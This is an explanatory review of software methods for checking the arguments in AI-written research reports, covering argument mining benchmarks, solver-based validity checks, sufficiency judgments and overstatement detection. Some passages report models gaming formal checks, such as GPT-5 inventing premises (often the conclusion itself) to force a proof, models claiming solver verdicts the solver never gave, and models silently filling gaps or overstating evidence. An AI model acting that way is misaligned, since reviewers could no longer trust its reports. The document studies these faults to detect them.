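A single annotator compared the generated maps with the textbook's diagrams, ignoring small differences in wording. The system identified the main conclusion with 92.5% accuracy. For spans, its precision was 80.3% and its recall 72.9% (F1 75.7), and many mismatches came from sentences that the system had merged and the textbook had split. It got 80.6% of the links right, but this figure covers only arguments in which at least two of its statements matched the textbook's, because otherwise there was no link to compare. The link score therefore excludes the arguments where the system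 did worst at finding statements.

Two other annotators used a scale from 1 to 3 to rate the features that are harder to count. Their ratings averaged 2.86 for missing premises, 2.90 for undercutters and 2.85 for telling linked premises from independent ones. The undercutter score is less impressive than it looks, since only eight arguments included any and arguments that needed none were meant to get a 3. If all the other arguments scored 3, those eight averaged about 2.5. The annotators also gave the maps 2.96 for completeness, although by the first annotator's count the system had missed more than a quarter of the textbook's statements. Perhaps the merged boxes contained most of what seemed to be missing.

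The maps varied considerably from run to run. Pirozelli and colleagues generated one set for each model, so their scores reflect a single run. They suggest that generating several maps and choosing the most coherent may work better. This could mislead a reviewer looking for faults, because the most coherent map of an incoherent argument is probably not the most accurate. It seems safer to compare the maps and reread the text wherever they differ.

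### The benchmark test

The second test used two standard collections, AAEC (the 402 student essays that Stab and Gurevych annotated) and AbstRCT (abstracts from medical trials). To fit the collections' labels, Pirozelli and colleagues turned off the steps for merging, rewriting, missing premises and undercutters, so they tested those steps only on the textbook arguments. They compared their results with those in *End-to-end Argument Mining with Cross-corpora Multi-task Learning* (Morio, Ozaki and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model on several annotated collections to make up for the shortage of examples. The table gives F1 scores under exact matching, along with a newer result on the essays.

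| System | Input | Essays (AAEC): spans | Essays: links | Abstracts (AbstRCT): spans | Abstracts: links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Text only | 33.0 | 0.41 | 59.7 | 20.8 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Text and correct components | – | 22.9 | – | 51.5 |
| Morio and colleagues | Text only | 85.2 | 55.7 | 70.9 | 39.7 |
| Das and colleagues | Text only | 87.8 | 63.7 | – | – |

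From the text alone, the pipeline recovered almost none of the essays' links. Exact matching explains much of this, because a link counts only if the spans at both ends match the annotators' exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues rescored the spans, requiring only an overlap of 0.6, F1 was about 82 on the essays and 68 on the abstracts, so the system usually found the right passage but set slightly different boundaries. A rough calculation for the abstracts fits this explanation. If 59.7% of spans are right, both ends of a link match about 36% of the time, and 36% of 51.5 (the score with correct components) is about 18, close to the actual 20.8. For the essays, the same calculation gives 2.5 rather than 0.41. The overlap analysis found almost no exact matches on the essays, which fits the 0.41 but is hard to reconcile with a span score of 33.

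These end-to-end scores understate how useful the maps might be, because a reviewer doesn't need each component's boundaries to match the annotators' exactly, down to whether the word "therefore" is included. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in matching those boundaries, not in understanding the argument. That can't be the whole explanation for the essays, because even with the correct components supplied, the link score rose only to 22.9, less than half the 2022 system's score from the text alone. The essays are much longer than the abstracts, which probably lowers the score. A difference in conventions may also contribute, since the essay annotators linked premises to their targets but drew no links from claims to the main conclusion, whereas the pipeline is meant to connect everything to it.

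Pirozelli and colleagues describe the 51.5 on abstracts as an improvement of almost 12 points over the 39.7 of Morio and colleagues' 2022 system. The comparison is unfair because the newer system was given the correct components, while the 2022 system had to find them itself. With a span score of 70.9, the 2022 system would have identified both ends of a link correctly only about half the time. By that rough estimate, 39.7 was not far below the highest score it could have reached, whereas a system given the correct components could in principle reach 100. When neither system was given the components, the 2022 system was 19 points ahead on the abstracts and 55 ahead on the essays.

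The earlier system also had the advantage of training examples that showed where these particular annotators tended to place boundaries, which a general-purpose model with a written prompt has to guess.

### Fine-tuned models and newer prompted ones

Training on annotated examples can greatly improve results, at least for small models. Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, converted 19 collections to a common format and asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B whether one given argument supports another, attacks it or neither. With instructions alone it scored 28%, no better than guessing. One example of each answer in the prompt raised the score to 36%, and fine-tuning raised it to 87%. The test contained equal numbers of each answer, but most pairs of statements in ordinary text have no link, so the 87% is weak evidence of how well the model would find the few real links in a report.

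Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, found a similar contrast in finding and labelling spans. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to copy out a text and insert tags around its claims and premises. On the student essays its macro-F1 was 89.3, slightly above the human benchmark of 88.6, while small models with at most one example in the prompt mostly stayed below 23. But the 89.3 leaves out words where the copied text no longer lined up with the original, and two scoring methods that recovered many of those words gave 84.5 and 84.7, both below the human benchmark. Some of the model's apparent errors may also be the annotators' mistakes. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026), an earlier version of the study, describes cases where the model's label was arguably better.

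The same method scored only 56 on informal web comments. Das and colleagues' system also did much worse on messier writing, with a link score of 35.8 on consumers' comments about debt collection. To find out why, *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested four fine-tuned models on 17 collections. The models only had to tell argumentative sentences from non-argumentative ones. They did well on familiar collections and markedly worse on unseen ones, partly because they had learned which topic words tended to appear in arguments. The collections also use different definitions of an argument. None of the 17 consists of AI-written research reports, so a reviewer can't assume that a system with a link score of 64 on student essays would score close to that on such a report.

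A 2026 competition came closer to professional policy writing by using United Nations and UNESCO resolutions. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which classified whole paragraphs, linked them and chose tags for each from a set of 141. Working with paragraphs avoids the boundary problem, but one paragraph of a report can hold several premises and a conclusion, and a map of paragraphs would leave out the steps from those premises to the conclusion. Even choosing the tags was difficult, with a micro-F1 of 40.1 after further tuning.

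Even with more lenient scoring, systems miss most of the links between statements. Bhargava and colleagues accepted spans that overlapped by half. They tested fine-tuned models and prompted open models on broadcast debates, Reddit threads and the conversation of people playing a mystery game. The highest link recall was 24%, on the broadcast debates, and only 40% of the links that system proposed were correct. On the mystery game, no system found more than 8% of the links. When the systems did pair the right statements, they nearly always labelled support correctly and usually labelled attacks correctly. Most of the links they proposed were between neighbouring statements, which is a bad sign for long documents.

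In the same study, models that produced the whole map in one pass got better link scores than models that first extracted the statements and then linked them. This somewhat weakens Pirozelli and colleagues' reason for splitting the work into steps. However, Bhargava and colleagues used much smaller models and only two steps, so it is unclear which approach is better for stronger models.

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested linking on its own by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 models pairs of correctly identified components from the same paragraph of an essay. In their best set-up, two instances of a model argued about the uncertain pairs and a third judged the debate. F1 was 63 for support and 43 for attack, with a macro-F1 of 58.5. Debating every pair lowered the macro-F1 to 56.1. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model that they fine-tuned on the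 essays, reached only 52.2, mainly because it rarely recognised attacks, but it was better at recognising pairs with no link (F1 of 79 against 70).

That last result matters to a reviewer because an invented link can make an unsupported conclusion look supported. Missed links cause false alarms, because supported conclusions then look unsupported. Suppose a report has 50 conclusions, 45 of which rest on one premise each and 5 on nothing. Software that found 24% of the links and invented none would show about 39 conclusions as unsupported, but only 5 of those would be real faults. If it found 64% of the links, it would still show about 21 as unsupported. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may well do better. For now, when the map shows no support for a conclusion, a reviewer should check the text before reporting a fault.

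### Checking a generated map

An ordinary program can easily catch some mistakes in a generated map. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took correct maps of 112 short texts, each with three to ten statements, and planted errors such as duplicate labels, arrows that lead nowhere and loops. They had Gemini 3.7 Flash review each map three times. Depending on the type of error, it caught between 93% and 100% of them in all three runs. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct maps, and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2% of the correct maps. It wrongly flagged maps with undercutters more often, in some cases because it treated a statement that blocks a step as one that supports it.

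An exact checking program caught every planted error, raised no false alarms and took about a millisecond per map. Such a program can also find invented statements by checking that every statement occurs in the source text. This check needs the original wording, so a system that rewrites statements for clarity has to store the original beside the new version.

Loops and isolated statements, two of the defects these programs look for, are worth checking before anyone repairs them, because they may be either extraction errors or flaws in the report itself. A loop may reflect circular reasoning, and the author may have asserted an isolated statement without connecting it to anything.

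### What a correct arrow means

Even a perfect map would show only what the author offered as support. A correct map of the hospital report has a chain of arrows from the three hospitals to the recommendation for all thirty, even though that support is weak. A high score in this field means only that the software's output matches annotators' judgments about which statements an author meant as reasons.

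Adding missing premises can make a bad argument look complete. One of the textbook arguments holds that God must inspire beavers, because they build sophisticated dams without centuries of accumulated knowledge. Pirozelli and colleagues' system supplied several premises, including that natural mechanisms alone can't produce such dams, and that if natural mechanisms and cultural learning can't explain an animal's constructions, divine inspiration does. The conclusion now has several premises beneath it, so a program that looked only for empty branches would pass it. A human reader can see which premises to dispute, starting with the one that rules out instinct.

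The added premises can also be repetitive. For an argument about which corridor some thieves took, the system supplied five premises, four of which are variations on the idea that a well-trained guard would have been awake and would have noticed the thieves. Somebody still has to decide which additions the argument needs and whether they are true. Each step then needs a separate test of whether its premises justify its conclusion.

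## Testing whether each step follows

Once the map is finished, a reviewer has to test each arrow separately. Software can help by searching for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, by having a language model judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, or by working out which claims can still be accepted despite the objections to them.

### Searching for a counterexample

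The formal method tests whether a step is valid. A person or a language model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. A program called a solver then checks whether the premises and the denial of the conclusion can all be true at once. If they can't, the step is valid. In symbols, premises $P$ entail a conclusion $H$ when $P \land \neg H$ is unsatisfiable. If they can, the solver can often produce a counterexample, which for the step from three hospitals to all thirty might be a fourth hospital where waits did not fall.

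A solver can use only the formulas it is given. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cube A to the left of a tetrahedron B. Any reader can infer that A is not a tetrahedron, but a solver can't derive this without an added rule that no cube is a tetrahedron.

This literalness causes false alarms but also exposes gaps that readers overlook. *Implicit premises*, an online teaching text, points out that purely factual premises can never validly support a conclusion about what someone should do. A solver would therefore reject the testing memo's final step, from "testing reduces incidents" and "testing is cheap" to "governments should require it". Even premise D, that the benefits outweigh the costs, would not be enough without a rule such as "governments should require whatever does more good than harm".

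### GAAR, stage by stage

Few arguments are ready for translation, because authors leave out premises and repeat themselves. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), a system that rewrites an argument before testing it. GAAR processes a passage of a few sentences to a few paragraphs in six stages, and a language model carries out all but the fourth.

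1. The model looks for fallacies. A formal fallacy has an invalid form, as in "if it's snowing, it's cold; it's cold; so it's snowing". An informal fallacy goes wrong in some other way, such as generalising from one dog bite to all dogs.
2. The model writes out the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion. Its instructions explain how to do this for deduction, induction (generalising from cases), analogy and abduction (inferring the best explanation).
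3. The model translates the result into logic, with a key to the symbols.
4. A solver tests validity. If the argument is invalid, GAAR goes back to stage 2. If it is valid, the solver prunes every premise that no proof of the conclusion uses. Arguments with formal fallacies skip this stage, since a faithful version of them can't pass.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English, which makes the logical connections plainer.
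6. The model compares this version with the original for accuracy (the premises and conclusion match what the author meant), completeness (no necessary premise is missing) and parsimony (no rhetoric or repetition remains). If the version fails any of these tests, GAAR returns to stage 2 with feedback.

In one example, an author argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The author adds that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill. GAAR identified a false equivalence, which is an informal fallacy. It then supplied the rule that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being, and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver accepted the argument and pruned the premise about the morning-after pill, which the proof didn't need. In stage 6 the model flagged the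 rule as too general, so in the second round it wrote one that mentions only contraception and abortion, and this version passed every test.

The model rated the final version complete even though it omits the morning-after pill, which was part of the author's case. The narrower rule is also harder to test. A critic could challenge the general rule with other cases, such as forced sterilisation, which also prevents potential human beings from developing and which few people would allow. A rule that covers only contraception and abortion leaves no other cases to test it against, so it does little more than restate the step.

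### What GAAR achieves

When Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of its reconstructions were valid. With plain prompts, the same model scored 59% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 81%. GAAR's perfect score mostly reflects its design, because it keeps revising until the solver accepts the argument.

A model judge then compared pairs of reconstructions for faithfulness to the original. Excluding ties, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt beat GAAR in 48.8% of comparisons, so the two were about equal. Sonnet with a plain prompt beat GAAR in 44.6%, and AAR, an earlier system that treats every argument as deductive and free of fallacies, did so in only 21.4%. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also approved GAAR's output in stage 6, and this may have favoured GAAR. The judge's agreement with a human expert was moderate (kappa 0.54).

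On arguments with formal fallacies, GAAR won 74% of comparisons with a version that lacked its special handling of fallacies. That version forced invalid arguments into a valid form, and so repaired the faults that a reviewer would want to see.

Ryu and colleagues also used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 2,850 arguments with their reconstructions. The arguments average 267 words, so a forty-page report would have to go through GAAR in many pieces. Their sources include debate handbooks, a debate website and a newspaper column, and OpenAI's models wrote just over half of them. The average reconstruction has 8.1 premises, 41% of them unstated. The unstated share was 37% for the ordinary AI-written arguments and between 42% and 52% for those by editors, educators and journalists, so a reviewer may have slightly fewer gaps to fill in AI-written arguments.

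Ryu and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on the Arguinas dataset and then on each of seven critical-thinking tasks. Both models did better on all seven than after training on the task alone. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 47.2 to 58.5 on judging answers to questions about American civil procedure, from 86.5 to 90.8 on choosing the correct missing warrant, and from 74.1 to 79.0 on logic questions from admission tests.

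However, training on the argument texts alone, without their reconstructions, raised that last score to 78.3. On the legal task, training on the texts alone gave a score of only 48.6, so the reconstructions seem to have mattered there. Results were also less consistent for a version of the smaller model that could already follow instructions, whose legal score fell from 65.4 to 61.8 after training on Arguinas. None of these tasks measures how well GAAR finds unsupported conclusions in a report.

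### The premise that makes anything valid

For inductive arguments, GAAR's instructions include a connecting premise, which states that if the evidence is true, the generalisation is true as well. The same device works on any step whatsoever. Take the step in the testing memo from claim 1, that labs with third-party testing reported fewer incidents, to claim 2, that testing reduces incidents. A solver rejects it, because the labs that hired testers might simply have been more careful. Now add this premise:

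- E (unstated). If labs with third-party testing reported fewer incidents, then testing reduces incidents.

Claim 2 now follows from claim 1 and E, although the memo contains no new evidence. The same method would make "Harry is a British subject" follow from "Harry drinks a lot of tea."

In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, deductivism is the view that all good arguments are deductively valid. The usual objection is that validity is too easy to achieve. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) state this exactly, noting that for any premises $P$ and conclusion $c$, adding the conditional $(\bigwedge P) \to c$ makes the argument valid. They conclude that validity can show that a reconstruction is complete but not that it is adequate. A paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2010* likewise warns that adding such conditionals could make even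 clearly invalid reasoning valid.

The reviewer therefore needs to judge whether the added premise, E, should be believed. One way to test E is to state it as the general rule that whenever places with X have fewer cases of Y, X reduces Y. This rule is false, because towns with ski shops probably have fewer cases of heatstroke, but ski shops don't prevent heatstroke. The memo therefore needs some reason to think that testing, unlike ski shops, causes the difference.

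Replacing E with premises that somebody can check also helps. The hand-drawn map had two, that labs reporting fewer incidents really had fewer (A) and that no other difference between the labs explains the lower number (B). Like E, they make the step valid when combined with the rule that testing must account for any difference that nothing else explains. A reviewer can check A by looking at the labs' definitions of an incident, and B by looking at their records from before testing began, but with E the reviewer has no indication of where to look. E also stops GAAR from pruning irrelevant evidence, because when all the evidence goes into one "if" clause, the proof needs every item, including any irrelevant statistic.

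Pastor and Oostdijk require any conditional an annotator adds to fit an argumentation scheme, a familiar pattern of everyday reasoning such as an appeal to an expert. In one of their examples, a Twitter user concludes that a vaccine's protection against infection was unproven because Birx said so. Under the scheme "argument from position to know", the added premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, which a reader can investigate. Annotators still disagree under this restriction. When they decided whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an unstated premise or conclusion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.52.

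Language models are fairly good at proposing candidate warrants. *WarrantScore* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants that GPT-4 wrote and 45.5% of those that people wrote. But the experts were supposed to accept any relevant, non-trivial warrant that the inference needed, even if they disagreed with it, so these rates don't measure whether the warrants are true.

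### When the translation is wrong

A solver's verdict applies only to the formulas, which may not match what the text means. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that won't run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The second kind produces a normal-looking verdict instead of an error message, so a reviewer has to compare the formulas with the text to find the mistake. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) catalogues common mistakes, including writing "some" for "all", reversing a conditional, dropping a condition and introducing a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.

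Kim and colleagues gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When the models translated and proved in a single pass, they usually reported failure rather than force a proof. In another set-up, they had to translate the problem first, then prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule by inventing premises in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the invented premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the premises before and after the proof exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they came in the first translation. In a single-pass run, for example, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the model judge missed the change.

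A correct verdict from the solver doesn't show that the translation is correct either, since Brunello and colleagues note that incorrect formulas can produce a correct verdict. Comparing the translation with a single reference answer isn't reliable either, because a sentence can have several acceptable translations. They give three for "Every student passed some exam", only one of which mentions grades.

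Real documents make translation harder. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements as premises and statements about the agreements as conclusions. They relabelled 400 examples by strict logic and found that 71 conclusions originally labelled as following from the premises needed an extra assumption. For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. It doesn't follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes "stated in the Agreement", because the agreement might not state that purpose. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels (kappa 0.63), and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed such an assumption.

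Wang and colleagues then compared asking a model directly for a verdict with having it translate the text for Z3, a widely used solver. This table shows the results for three models as percentages of the full test set.

| Model | Correct: direct | Correct: solver | Unsupported but accepted: direct | Unsupported but accepted: solver | Supported but missed: direct | Supported but missed: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
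| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 45.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 60.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 48.3 | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |

When asked directly, these models tended to fill gaps in an argument without saying so and to accept too many conclusions. With the solver, they accepted fewer unsupported conclusions but rejected many supported ones. Some of the lost accuracy came from code that never ran, which happened in 23.6% of DeepSeek's cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all its code to run, sometimes after corrections, and its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. The formal method may therefore be worthwhile with models that are better at translating arguments into code.

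A reviewer should run the solver separately and keep its output. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to produce the solver's verdict themselves, every model reported some definite verdicts that the real solver did not give, at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%.

By contrast, a human expert found 207 of 209 GAAR translations correct, probably because GAAR had already rewritten the premises as short, regular sentences. The expert checked the formulas against those sentences, so the figure doesn't cover mistakes in the rewriting.

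Formal checking works well for finding errors in logical form, such as a missing premise or a step from "some" to "all". It can also find contradictory premises if the reviewer runs the solver on the premises alone. It can't detect a false premise or omitted counter-evidence, or measure how strongly the premises of an inductive step support its conclusion.

### Judging whether the support is enough

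Most steps in a research report need to be tested for sufficiency, which is a matter of degree. Early programs were trained to classify arguments using student essays that Stab and Gurevych had labelled. *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* tested the idea that a language model should be able to generate the conclusion of a sufficient argument from its premises. The best version reached an F1 of 88.5, on par with human experts, but the generated conclusions contributed little to that score. A label of "insufficient" also doesn't explain what is missing.

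Prompted models can explain their verdicts. *Critical Inker* (2026), a tool for AI-assisted writing, prompts a model to find the evidence for a sentence, assume the evidence is true, reason through the step and return "valid" or "invalid". The model also names the flaw and states what the step would need to be valid. Assuming the evidence is true is sensible because it keeps doubts about a figure from affecting the verdict on the inference. Strict validity is the wrong standard for most reports, so a reviewer could replace the two verdicts with a scale from no support to enough support for the conclusion as worded.

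Models can confuse a plausible conclusion with a supported one. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found this bias in 12 of 14 models, ranging from below 2 percentage points in the best models to 46.9 in weaker ones. The bias matters here because unsupported conclusions in a well-written report usually sound plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tests models on arguments that share the same forms but have plausible or implausible content. A reviewer can use a similar technique by disguising the subject of an argument ("firms with X reported fewer cases of Y, so X reduces Y"), asking the model again whether the conclusion follows, and checking whether the verdict changes.

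Results on judging arguments are uneven. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 tasks. On the group of tasks that includes detecting fallacies and choosing warrants, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 with a plain prompt. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) had several models review safety arguments. Their overall ratings were similar, but agreement on the criterion of "argument criticism and defeat" was worse than chance (kappa = −0.15).

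Newer models do better on some judgments. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The exception was soundness, the quality the experts found hardest to agree on, where the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The soundness of a research idea is close enough to sufficiency, though not quite the same, that this result suggests caution about a single model's verdict.

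### Critical questions

A more specific approach is to ask the standard critical questions for the type of argument being used. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued 60 such types, called argumentation schemes. The step from claim 1 to claim 2 is an "argument from correlation to cause", for which the usual questions are whether the correlation is real, whether it could be a coincidence, and whether some third factor could cause both things. In the memo, the first and last questions reveal the same gaps as premises A and B.

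*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate such questions. The entry prompts a model to write questions about the text, using the relevant schemes and their question templates. It then prompts the model to act as a strict, sceptical judge and choose the best three. A reviewer can manage three good questions, but somebody still has to answer them, often with information from outside the report. If the system picks the wrong scheme, the questions may miss the fault.

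Graded judgments and critical questions can catch hasty generalisations and weak causal claims without translating the argument into logic. A critical question may also prompt the reviewer to look for omitted evidence. However, the model can supply an assumption without stating it and then approve the step, and there is no formula to inspect for the error. Making the model list every assumption before it gives a verdict would expose some of these errors.

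### Attacks and counter-attacks

A report may raise objections to its own claims and then answer them. Argumentation frameworks, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, work out which claims remain standing. In their basic form they ignore the content of the claims and use only the attacks between them. Suppose a longer version of the testing memo contains these three:

- a. Testing reduces incidents.
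- b. The labs that hired testers already had fewer incidents before testing began, so the comparison doesn't show that testing helped.
- c. The earlier counts left out minor incidents, so they can't be compared with the later ones.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. A claim is "in" if all its attackers are out, and "out" if at least one attacker is in. Nothing attacks c, so c is in. Therefore b is out, and since b is the only attacker of a, a is in. If the author deletes c, b becomes in and a becomes out.

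If b and c attack each other, the cautious answer is to leave all three undecided. The framework also allows two defensible positions, one containing a and c, the other only b. Each is an admissible set, meaning its members don't attack one another and it counter-attacks every outside attacker. A reviewer who accepts only what belongs to both positions accepts none of the three, because the positions have no members in common.

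In the original example, c defended a without adding any evidence for it. A basic framework accepts any unattacked claim by default, even one with no support, so it can't find the simplest kind of unsupported conclusion. It can find a conclusion that remains in the report despite an unanswered objection, provided the argument map includes that objection.

*The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) uses an argument graph with both support and attack arrows to check risk assessments by a team of AI agents. The system extracts claims from the report, classifies pairs of them as support, attack or unrelated, and uses a solver to find large admissible sets. Users can add facts that may attack the report's claims but that no claim can attack. The system sends attacked claims and the reasoning behind them back to the agents for revision.

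On student essays, the best model scored 94.4 at finding which words belong to an argument and 87.0 at finding exact spans, without separating claims from premises. For classifying pairs in short argumentative texts, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 81, and ModernBERT, the far smaller model that the system uses, had 79. In that test the spans were already correct and half the pairs were unrelated, whereas in a long report nearly all pairs are unrelated. ModernBERT wrongly linked about 19% of the unrelated pairs. A report with 100 claims has 9,900 ordered pairs, so at that rate it would get roughly 1,800 false links. The rate may be lower for distant claims. The system can also restrict comparisons to nearby sections, but it would then miss links between distant chapters.

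One false attack can cause a sound claim to be rejected, which can then affect every claim that depends on it. Cakar and Kristensson acknowledge that the effects of an attack travel extremely far in maps where most arrows are support. The map of their AI-written risk assessment was like this, with 12 support arrows for every attack, compared with 4 in the map of a 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain. When a report contains so few objections, most of its claims are accepted by default.

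To test the system, Cakar and Kristensson planted facts that contradicted hand-picked statements. The system identified attacks from these facts, and the attack rate roughly tripled, but they don't report how many contradictions it missed or how many attacks were false. The test also covers only factual conflict. A listed fact such as "waits rose at a fourth hospital" could attack the claim that the software shortens waits everywhere. Without such a fact, the system would not challenge the inference from three hospitals to thirty unless the report itself contained an objection.

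## Checking whether conclusions overstate the evidence

A conclusion can be based on accurate, relevant evidence and still claim more than that evidence shows. A sufficiency test would mark the inference as weak, but the reviewer also needs to know which words overstate the evidence and what the author could have written instead.

Language models are known to overstate evidence. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models made the results sound more general than the originals did, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, but some papers written by AI agents in 2026 also overstate their evidence.

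### Comparing a claim with its evidence

The reviewer first copies every claim in the summary, conclusion and recommendations word for word, leaving out background. For each claim, the reviewer finds the relevant passages, tables and figures in the body, including any that count against it. Searching for the claim's keywords tends to turn up passages that agree with it, so it helps to also search for words like "except" and "limitation" and to check the tables for cases that contradict it.

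The next step is to check whether the claim matches those passages in scope, certainty and causal wording. Suppose the summary of the hospital report contains the sentence "The software reliably cuts waiting times", and the only evidence is the 12% fall on page 12.

| | Wording of the claim | Evidence on page 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Waiting times in general | Average waits at three hospitals, over one year |
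| Certainty | "Reliably" | One average, with no sign of how much the hospitals differed |
| Cause | "Cuts" | Waits fell after installation, and nothing rules out other causes |

A reviewer can check causal wording with the four-level scale in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), which researchers use to compare a finding in a paper with the version in a news story. The levels are no stated relationship, "X is associated with Y", "X might cause Y under circumstance Z", and an outright causal claim. The summary sentence makes an outright causal claim, but the evidence on page 12 supports only an association.

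Finally, the reviewer rewrites the claim to be as strong as the evidence allows: "Average waits at three hospitals fell by 12% in the year after they installed the software." This is more useful than "The software may cut waiting times", which sounds cautious but leaves out that the evidence covers three hospitals and one year.

### Recurring patterns

Some overstatements are common enough to put on a checklist. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a system that drafts medical reviews and then scans the draft for 12 of them. Several would be just as much at home in a policy report:

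- Causal wording for observational data, such as "smoking caused increased mortality" in a study that only followed smokers and non-smokers over time.
- Generalising beyond the cases tested, such as advice for "all patients with cancer" from a study of one type of breast cancer.
- Long-term conclusions from a short study, such as a "long-term survival benefit" from 12 months of data.
- Claims to beat something the study never tested, such as "superior to standard chemotherapy" without a direct comparison.
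- Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, such as "no difference in mortality" from two trials with 200 participants.

Lin and Yeh haven't measured the scanner's precision or recall. Their smoking example shows why a suspicious phrase alone doesn't prove that a sentence overstates its evidence. Smoking does increase mortality, and a review that cited the wider evidence could state this outright. The sentence is an overstatement only if that one study is its only support.

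A scanner that looks for words like "all" and "proves" will also miss generics, which are general statements without such words, like "statins reduce cholesterol". Readers can take a generic to cover far more cases than the study did. Earlier research found that language models overuse generics in science summaries, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that this may be because the models overrate how credible generics are.

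In technical subjects, the reviewer may need to know the field to see that a word claims too much. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give an example from interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Suppose researchers can use a model's activations at one layer (the numbers that layer computes) to predict whether the model will refuse a request. They can then claim that refusal is "decodable" from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).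 A lay reader could easily take all of these claims to mean the same thing.

### RIGOURATE

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether machine-learning papers overstate their evidence. It takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, looks for evidence only in the rest of that paper, and gives each claim a score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short explanation.

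The study used 872 papers submitted to the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, with their peer reviews. To limit the effect of disagreements between reviewers, it included only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. Eight language models, five of which can read images, picked out 10,641 claims by majority vote and selected the passages, figures and tables that supported each one. In manual spot checks, the models were right about more than 98% of 200 sentences and more than 91% of 100 pairs of claims and evidence.

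The models then scored each claim using the paper alone, and again with each peer review added. Adding a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average. It raised 73% of the scores that started at 0.3 or below and lowered 79% of those that started at 0.7 or above. James and colleagues interpret this as calibration, but chance could produce some of this pattern, since a second score tends to be less extreme than an unusually high or low first one.

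For the human check, two PhD-level raters each judged 30 claims with their evidence on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between the models' scores and the human ratings was 0.62. This figure doesn't measure how well the two raters agreed with each other, and 30 claims is a small sample of 10,641.

James and colleagues next trained models to do both jobs. The best model at retrieving evidence, a fine-tuned Qwen3-Reranker-8B, had a mean average precision of 54.2, up from 45.9 before training. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when supporting passages are ranked above the rest. About 40% of the candidate passages in the test set were supporting, so by a rough calculation a random order would score about 40. The model usually ranked a supporting passage at or near the top, but its first 20 results contained only 48% of the supporting passages. Claims had about 23 supporting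 passages on average, so even a perfect ranking would have left some out of the first 20.

James and colleagues told the annotating models to select sentences that support the claim, which is also the wrong criterion for a reviewer's purposes. A sentence reporting that a paper's method lost on one dataset doesn't support the claim that the method always wins, so the system may leave out the evidence that shows the claim is too broad.

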